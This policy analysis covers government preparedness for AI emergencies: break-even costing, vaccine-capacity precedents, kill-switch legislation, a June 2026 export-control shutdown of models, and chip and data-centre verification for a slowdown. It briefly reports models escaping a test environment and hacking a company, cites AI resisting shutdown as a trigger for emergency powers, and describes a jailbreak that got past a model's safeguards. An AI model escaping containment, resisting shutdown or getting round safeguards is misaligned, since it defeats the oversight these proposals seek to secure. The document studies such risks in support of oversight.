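Government economists have a more modest method, break-even analysis, for benefits they can't measure. It starts from the cost and works out how large the benefit, or how likely the danger, would have to be to justify it. Gibson and Tang (2025) discuss it for AI, together with real options and the precautionary principle, in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper. They think standard cost-benefit analysis fits AI rules badly, because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the possible harm is close to existential. They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution while treating any set of rules as an investment that they can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence comes in. A finance ministry can't choose between spending $2 billion and $20 billion on the basis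 of caution alone. With a break-even figure, officials can at least debate whether the danger is likely enough, or the benefit large enough, to justify a given sum.

The method's best-known advocate is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012. His paper *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) opens with a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The US Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and could put a price on only $265 million to $396 million of benefits. It went ahead because of factors it couldn't price, such as that many of the victims are very young children and the driver is sometimes the child's own parent. On most reasonable assumptions the gap is at least $200 million, so the department had to judge whether the unpriced benefits were worth that much.

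Sunstein suggests several ways to keep such a judgement from being arbitrary. Officials who don't know a benefit exactly may still be confident that it is above or below some figure, and that can be enough to show whether it exceeds the break-even point. In the standby example, someone sure that *q* is at least 15% doesn't need to know whether it is 20% or 60%. Officials can also compare the benefit with something that already has an accepted value, such as the roughly $9 million that US agencies then used for preventing one expected death. If neither approach works, they can state what would have to be true for the spending to be justified and what information is missing.

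LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by the end of 2050, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 10.3% break-even point. An event that kills 50 people counts as a disaster in that survey, and at $9 million each those deaths come to $450 million, less than 1% of the $80 billion in the example. The forecast also covers about 25 years rather than ten, and it includes disasters that a standby office could do nothing about.

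In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) raises a more basic doubt about break-even analysis, which is whether officials who can't estimate a risk can reliably say how high or low it might be. He points out that groups tend to dismiss disasters they haven't experienced, and that each quiet year makes them more confident. Agencies failed to imagine that a tsunami could lead to a reactor meltdown. He also warns about tail risks, where the most likely harm is well below the break-even point but there is a small chance of something enormously worse.

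The standby office shows how this happens. With *q* at 10%, *B* has to be about 83 for the office to break even. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the avoidable loss in an emergency is only 10 and a 5% chance that it is 2,000. An official who asks whether the loss will probably exceed 83 will answer no and reject the office. But the average loss is 109.5, which makes *V* about +0.9. Farber concludes only that the case for break-even analysis is unproven, and thinks more formal methods or a plain description of the risks might sometimes work better. For AI, it is sensible to compare the break-even point with the average loss, and to state separately how much of that average comes from the worst cases, because almost any spending can seem justified if nearly all of it does.

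### The vaccine calculations

Vaccine factories are the best worked example of paying in advance for the ability to act. During the Covid-19 pandemic, economists began working out how much manufacturing capacity governments should buy before knowing which vaccines would work.

*Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) modelled this choice for each country. It estimated a vaccine's chance of success by multiplying four probabilities: that any vaccine against the virus is feasible, that the general technology works, that the particular variant of it works, and that the individual candidate gets through trials and into mass production. For a messenger RNA vaccine in the last stage of trials in August 2020, the estimate was 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 22%. Because any one candidate would probably fail, the paper's solution was to buy factories for many candidates at once,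 including 27 for the United States.

For the world, the best plan was to install capacity for 2.3 billion courses a month, of which only about 0.5 billion would be for vaccines that worked. In the terms used here, *k* was below 25%. The plan's expected benefits were still $137 per person, against costs of $37, because each month of the pandemic did so much damage. Spending half as much would still have produced $109 of benefit per person. These figures depend on a price of $10 for each course of yearly capacity and on vaccines arriving three months sooner. If they arrived six months sooner, the benefit would be $225.

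By early 2021, governments had paid in advance for enough capacity to make 3.75 billion courses a year of vaccines that went on to succeed. The model had recommended enough for 7.12 billion. Ahuja and colleagues expected the shortfall to delay worldwide vaccination from October 2021 to June 2022, at a cost of $1.14 trillion. When they checked their forecasts, they found they had been somewhat too pessimistic about the vaccines and too optimistic in assuming that better treatment and other measures would halve the harm before vaccines arrived.

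In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimated that the pandemic was causing $1 trillion of harm a month, counting health and education as well as lost output. On that basis, capacity for 3 billion vaccine courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion, or more than $5,800 a course. Capacity for another billion courses would be worth $989 a course if the factories were ready by April 2021, and $576 if they were ready by July. Manufacturers were selling courses for only $6 to $40, so they had little reason to build this extra capacity themselves.

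Those studies valued capacity bought after the emergency had begun. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) asked what it is worth to build the factories before anyone knows what the next virus will be, which is the question that matters for standby capacity.

Glennerster and colleagues first estimated how often pandemics occur. Earlier researchers had catalogued 476 significant epidemics since 1600, and the 271 with good enough records show a fairly stable relationship between small and large ones. Glennerster's team combined this pattern with the number of epidemics in the most recent 20 years of the data, and estimated that a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 has about a 1% chance of arriving in any year.

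Next they estimated the damage. They valued each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide average, and used data from five past epidemics to estimate lost output and from Covid-19 to estimate lost schooling. They put the expected cost of pandemics to the world at $712 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of it from deaths. Such estimates are still changing. *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan 2022), a set of slides from the previous November, had put the figure at $800 billion.

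The programme they propose would install capacity to make 24 billion vaccine courses a year for $60 billion, an average of $2.50 per course of annual capacity. About 8% of the capacity wears out each year, so upkeep adds $5 billion annually. Together with factories built during the pandemic, this would be enough to vaccinate 70% of the world's people within six months, about seven months sooner than otherwise. They use a demanding comparison, and the right one for *B*: a world that also makes vaccines as fast as it can but starts building capacity only when the pandemic arrives.

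| Expected present value, billions of dollars | Build in advance | Build when the pandemic comes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs, net of rent | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Benefits | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Net benefits | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The $504 billion counts only the next serious pandemic, although some of the factories would presumably still be there for the one after. The gain falls to $293 billion if pandemics are half as frequent, and to $288 billion if vaccines can remove only 30% of the remaining harm instead of 50%. It rises to more than $1 trillion with a discount rate of 2% instead of 4%. Glennerster and colleagues also did a break-even analysis, changing one assumption at a time. For the programme to be a mistake, pandemics would have to be 20 times rarer than they estimate, or the share of capacity that is immediately usable would have to fall from 30% to 1.2%.

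They assume owners will recover 70% of the cost by renting out the factories for ordinary vaccines between pandemics. That seems generous, because the programme adds capacity beyond what ordinary vaccination needs. Without any rent, the cost under their formula rises by about $100 billion, but the gain would still be around $400 billion.

They also assume that governments will use the capacity once a serious pandemic arrives, so *u* is in effect 100%. This assumption matters little, because on their figures the programme would break even if governments used it in only about 8% of serious pandemics, and at 50% it would still gain roughly $230 billion. The AI office in the first example failed to break even with the same *u* of 50% because the simple calculation gave it benefits of only four times its cost. For the vaccine factories, the ratio is about fifteen. With a ratio that high, an investment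 can still be worth making if leaders hesitate, the capacity decays and some of the estimates are wrong.

### The inputs that AI lacks

AI has no record comparable to the 476 epidemics, only forecasts that disagree. Even a good count of past AI incidents would be weak evidence about *q*, because the epidemic method depends on the relative frequency of small and large events staying the same for centuries. AI's abilities change from month to month, so there is no reason to expect the same stability.

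The size of the loss is just as hard to estimate. Glennerster and colleagues cap the death toll of their pandemics at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu, and removing the cap more than doubles the expected annual loss, to almost $1.5 trillion. AI has had no comparable disaster on which to base a cap, so the analyst has to choose one, and that choice may determine the result. *B* also depends on how much of the harm the action would prevent. Vaccines are tested in trials, but nobody has tested withdrawing a widely used model during an emergency, and it might achieve little if criminals already had copies.

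Using the capacity needlessly is a larger problem for AI than for vaccines. An idle vaccine factory wastes money, though it can make flu vaccine instead. A mistaken order to shut down a model that hospitals and banks rely on could do serious damage. There is too little experience with such orders to estimate *C* or how often leaders would give one by mistake.

The remaining inputs are easier to estimate. *K* is a budget, and people who run comparable offices could say what theirs cost. A government can measure *k* by running unannounced drills and counting how often the capacity works, and past emergencies in other fields give some idea of *u*. An office asking for money could then publish the break-even value of *q* for several sizes of loss, and legislators could decide whether they think the danger is greater than that.

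## Emergency laws drafted before they are needed

The standby office in that calculation already had the legal power to get a dangerous model withdrawn. A government without that power can get it in three ways. Officials can draft a bill and keep it unpublished until an emergency, when parliament rushes it through. Parliament can enact a power now that stays dormant until a minister invokes it. Or the government can prepare nothing and stretch an old general power to cover the new case. This last approach has no upfront cost, and in June 2026 the US government used it to take two of the world's most capable AI models offline within hours. A prepared law therefore needs some advantage other than speed to be worth preparing.

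### From a flu bill to the Coronavirus Act

In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. One lesson was that hospitals, care services and registrars would need relief from some of their ordinary legal duties, so officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill but did not publish it. When Covid-19 arrived, they turned it into the Coronavirus Bill, which ministers introduced on 19 March 2020. The Commons passed it in one day, 23 March, without a formal vote. The Lords took two more days, and the bill became law on 25 March.

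The bill ran to more than 300 pages, and officials probably could not have written all of it in the weeks available without the flu draft. The reused material dealt largely with keeping services running. It covered emergency registration of retired doctors and nurses, simpler paperwork for detaining mental health patients, and faster registration of deaths.

The flu planners had prepared to cope with a virus as it spread, not to stop it by ordering everyone to stay at home. Ministers therefore imposed the lockdown in England, the pandemic's best-known emergency measure, through regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 rather than under the emergency Act. The Court of Appeal later accepted that the 1984 Act gave them the power to do so. Even a government with a bill ready had to stretch an existing power, because it had drafted the bill for a different response.

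Members of Parliament had almost no time to examine the Coronavirus Act 2020 before passing it, though they did win a Commons vote every six months on keeping the temporary powers, in addition to the two-year expiry date already in the bill. Mistakes soon appeared in the powers over people who might be infectious. When prosecutors reviewed the first cases in May 2020, they found that police had wrongly brought all 44 charges under the Act, compared with 12 of 187 under the lockdown regulations. Parliament hadn't debated those regulations before they took effect either, so haste can't be the whole explanation. Police were also using an unfamiliar power without training.

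Secrecy probably reduced scrutiny as much as speed did. The flu draft was written before the pandemic, so a committee could have examined it then, as one did with the draft of the Civil Contingencies Act, a general emergency law whose emergency powers no government has used. A government that drafts an AI emergency bill could publish it to allow the same scrutiny. The bill would also need a fast route to a vote. British ministers with a majority largely control the Commons timetable, but an American president can't make Congress take up a bill, so drafting one in advance is a much weaker option in the United States.

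### Powers enacted in advance

The most detailed proposal for a dormant government power over AI is a US House bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform company Hugging Face, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on the website of Lieu's office.

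If the U.S. Congress passes the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the law would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power. Within 90 days, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write a rule requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut it down altogether.

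The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, scaled to how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These measures are probably the most valuable part of the bill because they would reduce the harm from a mistaken order. A hospital that can switch to last year's model loses far less than one whose system shuts down.

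The Homeland Security secretary could use the emergency power after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, such as an AI sabotaging an instruction to shut down. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Homeland Security secretary could order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance through audits or inspections.

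Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. That would ruin a firm near the bill's revenue threshold, but a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from AI takes in more than that every day. The bill also lets the attorney general go to court, which may matter more to the largest companies.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is slow for an emergency law because officials can't order a shutdown over an incident that nobody has reported. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists much shorter deadlines elsewhere. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York allows 72 hours, and the European Union's code of practice sets two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical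 infrastructure. The voluntary standards on how to shut a model down could also appear three months after the requirement to be able to do so.

Lieu said in August that he wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act by the end of the year. The bill was still in committee late that month, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* page.

The British proposal is shorter and leaves more to ministers. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it as a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the country's rules on protecting computer networks. The text, which ControlAI published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an AI security or operational emergency. Enacting the clause would create only part of the option, because ministers would still have to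 write the regulations before the power existed.

Computer Weekly reports in *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* that data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order and hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises are an advantage over the American bill, which has no comparable requirement. An operator might discover in a drill that it can't switch off one customer's model without switching off a hospital's records, and it is much better to find that out before an emergency.

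ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and 11 MPs backed the clause, but the government did not endorse it. When the Commons considered the bill's remaining stages on 16 June, MPs rejected a different new clause, on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. That vote gives some idea of how such clauses fare without ministers' support. By 21 August the bill had reached the Lords.

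In a September 2025 report, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that ministers lacked the legal powers to step in during an AI crisis, and that safeguards resting on AI companies' voluntary commitments were fragile. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre wanted a future AI bill to include emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and the government would regularly test how well a response would work, with the leading companies taking part.

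Ministers may well use the power to obtain information more than any other. In the first hours of an incident they may not know which model is involved or whether criminals have copied it, and a power to shut things down is dangerous when they don't know what to shut down. The Centre modelled its framework on Britain's biological security strategy, so its plan also covers anticipating and preventing incidents, which neither kill-switch proposal does much to address.

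China has started from its general emergency system instead. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, which are prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. The authorities have used them for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four severity levels.

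An existing system saves a lot of lead time because the people who would respond already know their roles. But the AI guide is not binding, and Chinese rules still mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic dangers and commit in advance to safety measures at set levels of capability. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Their proposal would strengthen the first two phases but add little to officials' ability to stop a model once something has gone wrong.

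### Stretching export law in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

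The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the controls had been relaxed.

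The episode shows that a government can act quickly without a dedicated law, and that a large AI company can already switch off a model it hosts. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the AI Futures Project, goes further, arguing that the US government could require companies to slow frontier development today with essentially no more preparation, though preparation would make the slowdown more effective and less costly. The June order fits that argument. It achieved its immediate aim, and nearly everything that went badly concerned how the government chose its target, explained itself and let others object.

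No published standard defined how serious a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, had to be to justify withdrawing the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts of the jailbreak in dispute. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the use of a cyber weapon, and that the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had found a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

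Anthropic later tested other models and found that all of them, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. It also reported that government testers at CAISI agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is the source of both claims, which favour it, and the government has not published its own evidence, so an outsider can't say with confidence whether the action taken in June was a sensible precaution or a false alarm. With an agreed severity scale, the two sides could have argued about how severe the problem was, and not only about each other's motives. Anthropic and several other companies began drafting one afterwards.

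The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. It had used such letters for shipments of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered all foreign nationals. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 also never receives the model, so calling the answer an export is a considerable stretch. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework "facially plausible", but notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January because export law had not traditionally covered remote use of software.

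Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the statute that people use to challenge federal agencies in court, which leaves companies with few legal arguments. A suit filed on 23 June argued that the department had exceeded its authority. By then the models had been offline for 11 days, and the government ended the controls a week later. A company in this position has good reason to negotiate instead of waiting for a judge, so a power of doubtful legality can last a long time without a court ruling on it.

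The government did not publish the order or its reasons, and the public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that without broader safety rules, the department may have had no tool except private, one-off directives. Some observers suspected a grudge because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to confirm or refute.

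The improvised power then became something like a system for approving model releases. In an executive order of 2 June, the administration had promised a voluntary framework for showing models to the government before release and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in early July the administration cleared a wider release. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, blamed a lack of preparation and expert hiring for what he called an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reports.

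The framework was finalized in August, but the White House did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed as unresolved which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could shorten warning time abroad, because Britain's AISI depends on access to American models for much of its testing.

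### Safeguards to settle in advance

A standby law can put a time limit on the power itself or on each use of it. The two-year expiry date suited the Coronavirus Act because Parliament passed it during the emergency. In a standby AI law, the same clause might end the power after two uneventful years, just before it was needed. It would be more sensible to make each shutdown order lapse after a few weeks unless a court or legislature extends it, and to review the underlying power every five years or so. As drafted, the Kill Switch Act puts no time limit on either the power or individual orders, so an order could continue indefinitely.

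Renewal votes are also a better check if legislators can vote on each power separately. In September 2020 the Commons had 90 minutes to debate keeping the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers, and could only accept or reject them as a whole. Members approved them by 330 votes to 24. Few would have voted to end nurses' emergency registration just to remove a detention power.

Lawmakers designing an appeals process have to choose between speed and fairness. Under the U.S. Congress bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would have five days to answer. If the department didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force during this time, and the company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington. If Anthropic had received its June order under this timetable, it would have had an answer, possibly a refusal, by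 19 June, 11 days before the controls ended.

The British proposal would give operators as much notice as possible and a chance to challenge a shutdown in the High Court. That is fairer to an operator wrongly accused of hosting a dangerous project, but an AI system attacking a power grid could do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare their case. A law could allow an immediate shutdown for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend it, which would protect the operator without delaying the emergency response.

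These protections would not have helped Anthropic in June if the government had been free to ignore the new law and send the same letter. The Kill Switch Act might not have applied anyway, because a jailbreak that had harmed nobody would probably not count as a covered incident. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore proposes applying disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override to any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the government uses. Its proposal would still give the executive a temporary power to restrict models. The need to cover every legal authority seems the most important lesson of the June order for anyone drafting a standby law, since officials in a hurry will use whichever power has the fewest conditions.

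Who may invoke the power affects how fast a government can act and how easily it can abuse the power. The American bill gives the decision to one cabinet secretary, who must consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement. The August framework involves various officials with no single office in charge, which may slow a decision and make it harder to know whom to blame. An order aimed at one company is especially open to favouritism. The AI Futures Project points out that a government can't punish a firm it dislikes with a rule that binds every frontier company equally, such as a limit on the computing power each may use to develop new models. Its best guess at the ideal is a cap on each company's risk, judged by outside assessors, but it concedes that a hostile government could misuse such a cap more easily. A uniform limit is a poor way to stop one malfunctioning model, so a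 country with such a limit would probably still want the power to issue orders to individual companies.

Definitions go out of date faster than any other part of an AI law. The Kill Switch Act's threshold is $100 million of computing power at current cloud prices, so as prices fall, developers could train equally powerful models without reaching it. The bill therefore requires the department to update its definitions every year, taking account of what the systems can do and how companies release them. Giving an agency this power explicitly has mattered more in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

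Baroness Kidron proposes something similar in an amendment in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would bring a data centre of any size under the British bill if Ofcom, the communications regulator, judged that an incident there would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. A regulator could apply such a test the same week it noticed a new danger, without waiting for an annual update. But a company couldn't be sure in advance whether the law covered it, so the regulator would need to publish its reasons each time.

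## Hardware and verification tools that would make a slowdown possible

A government can order only the AI companies on its own soil to slow down, and few governments would hold back their own industry without knowing whether a rival country was doing the same. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether to pause dangerous AI development because China might carry on. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

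How confident a country must be in its rival's compliance before slowing down depends on the stakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down leaves it 10 better off than racing ahead if its rival also slows, and 40 worse off if the rival secretly keeps going. If *x* is the chance that the rival complies, the expected gain from slowing down is 10*x* − 40(1 − *x*), which is positive only when *x* is above 80%. At 50%, the country expects to end up 15 worse off than if it had raced ahead. Its leaders might want a slowdown, have a treaty ready to sign, and still refuse. Verification, which means checking compliance without relying on the other side's word, could raise *x* enough to change their decision.

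Fortune (2026) reports that no AI laboratory can credibly slow down alone without risking losing ground to less cautious rivals, which helps explain why leading figures at the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

People disagree about how much new technology a slowdown would require. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could already make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide by working alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, questioning them and examining the equipment. In the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says the technical tools aren't ready, so a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

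An inspector can easily tell whether a data centre is shut down, but it is much harder to tell whether a running one is doing inference (using an existing model to answer customers) or training the next model, because the same chips do both. Better verification tools would let data centres run during a slowdown, so hospitals and businesses could keep the AI they already use. This would make a slowdown much less disruptive, and leaders would be more likely to choose it.

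### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can't check what a chip is doing if they don't know where it is. They can estimate its location by sending it a message over the internet and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server that sent the message. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than the speed of light allows. Internet traffic takes indirect routes, so the chip may be much closer than this limit. The method can distinguish Virginia from Shenzhen, but probably not Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

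Accounts differ on whether chip tracking is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not confirm the account, and Foster cosponsors the tracking bill. But his account is believable, because Nvidia announced a tool in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country a chip is in.

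Location checks should cost little compared with the chips if they need only a software update and a network of servers. They reveal how many chips a company has and roughly where they are, which competitors would like to know, but nothing about the company's models. This is also their main limitation, because a chip in its declared location can still be used to train a forbidden model. The checks also fail if someone extracts the secret key that identifies a chip and uses it to respond from another machine.

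### Licences that expire

A stronger measure is a chip that works only while it has a valid licence. The manufacturer or a government would issue a digitally signed licence for a fixed period, and a security circuit would check the signature and disable or slow the chip once the licence expired. Officials could then slow AI development by renewing fewer licences, without the operator cooperation that a shutdown order requires.

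The length of the licence determines how quickly this works. If licences last 30 days and renewals are spread evenly over the month, half the chips stop within 15 days of the last renewal and all of them within 30. One-day licences would stop all the chips within a day, but a day-long failure of the licensing server would also stop them all.

Licensing is much less ready than location checks. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a bill in the new year requiring a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip can connect. The cost is also uncertain, because a licence is worthless if the owner can switch it off in software, and enforcing it in hardware probably means waiting for new chip designs. A licence need not reveal much about the owner's work. Its main weakness is that it gives power to whoever holds the signing key, including a hacker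 who steals it.

### Asking the chip what it computed

Some chips contain a secure module that can report which program the chip is running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer installs a secret key in the module. When a program loads, the module calculates a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program, and signs the hash with the key. An inspector with a list of approved fingerprints can then confirm that the chip loaded an approved model, without receiving a copy of the model. United Nations (2025), an advisory brief, lists hardware checks of this general kind as one of four routes to verification, along with human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, and protection for whistleblowers.

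Manufacturers already sell chips with such modules to customers who don't want to trust a cloud provider with their data, so the extra cost could be low. A national regulator could probably use them to check domestic companies, but using them between rival governments would be much harder. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit AI safety group, Cankaya thinks such governments are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. China, for example, would have to believe that an American chip reports accurately on American companies. A survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite found that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and nobody can patch a flaw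 in the silicon once the chip is installed.

Cryptography might eventually remove the need to trust the chip. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party prove to another that it ran the agreed code on the right data, without revealing the data. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite recent analyses that found one such technique, the zero-knowledge proof, promising but currently impractical at the scale of frontier models. They also point out that no technical method exists for verifying training, so laws that cover models based on the computing power used to train them depend on companies' own reports.

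### Watching the data centre

Inspectors can monitor the building instead of the chips. The simplest instruments, which measure electricity, heat and network traffic, are cheap and available now, but they reveal little beyond how busy the site is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that such measurements provide only clues, and that reasonable assurance would probably take some combination of tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and inspectors on site. The draft also suggests limiting how fast chips can exchange data, since training a large model needs much faster connections between chips than many kinds of inference do.

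Network taps are more informative. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a device on every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world. Each device hashes all the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the company keeps the original data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the company must enter the matching data into a sealed facility that both sides have arranged to protect. The facility reruns the work and reports only whether the result matches what the company declared.

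Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter copies everything sent to the inspector, so the company can confirm that only correct hashes are leaving. The device also rewrites each data packet's timing and technical labels, because a dishonest company might hide messages in them.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a company misreports a fraction *p* of its records and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

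1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Checking 3,200 records therefore gives a 96% chance of catching a company that falsifies one record in a thousand, even if it has billions of records. If the company falsifies only one in 100,000, a 96% chance of catching it requires about 320,000 checks.

A record can fail the check because of a fault rather than cheating. Suppose faults make 0.1% of honest records fail. In 3,200 checks, an honest company would then have about three failures, and a company that also falsified 0.1% of its records would have about six. That difference is weak evidence for accusing a nuclear power of breaking a treaty. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate failures. Cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain, but a cheater who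 can plausibly blame a malfunction may avoid that loss.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody knows yet what a full system would cost. Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept a full system only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of what the hardware it monitors costs. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, those limits are $1 billion and $100 million.

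Even with better engineering, the taps couldn't prevent secret work inside the building. They only stop the results from leaving through the cables, so guards still have to stop anyone from carrying out a hard drive. A more serious problem is that a cheater could use a different building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that an agreement would find and monitor the large data centres but might miss small secret ones. Researchers at a secret site could develop a better training method, but they couldn't then use it openly in the largest data centres, so the taps would still limit what they gained. Cankaya leaves other experts to determine how large a secret site would have to be to matter.

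### What engineers have built

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an August 2026 TIME article, reports on a small group of engineers working on this technology. One of the firms involved is Amodo, a hardware designer. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The recomputation uses DiFR, which allows for the small random differences that appear when a model runs the same request twice. Without that allowance, honest companies would constantly fail the check. Amodo is also working on ways to analyse power use and to wipe a chip's memory so that nothing stays hidden there.

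Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a separate test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the system, controls the test plan, and publishes the results, including the failures. This independent testing deserves more credit than the hardware, because a rival government wouldn't trust a verification system that only its inventors have attacked, and others probably shouldn't either.

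Amodo and Lucid want to prove narrow claims, such as that a set of chips is doing only inference, or that a company is running the same model that passed its safety tests. The parties would agree on the claims beforehand and keep model weights, customer data and training data private. Companies and governments haven't yet said which claims matter most, and some tools can verify only one kind, so engineers could build a tool that nobody needs.

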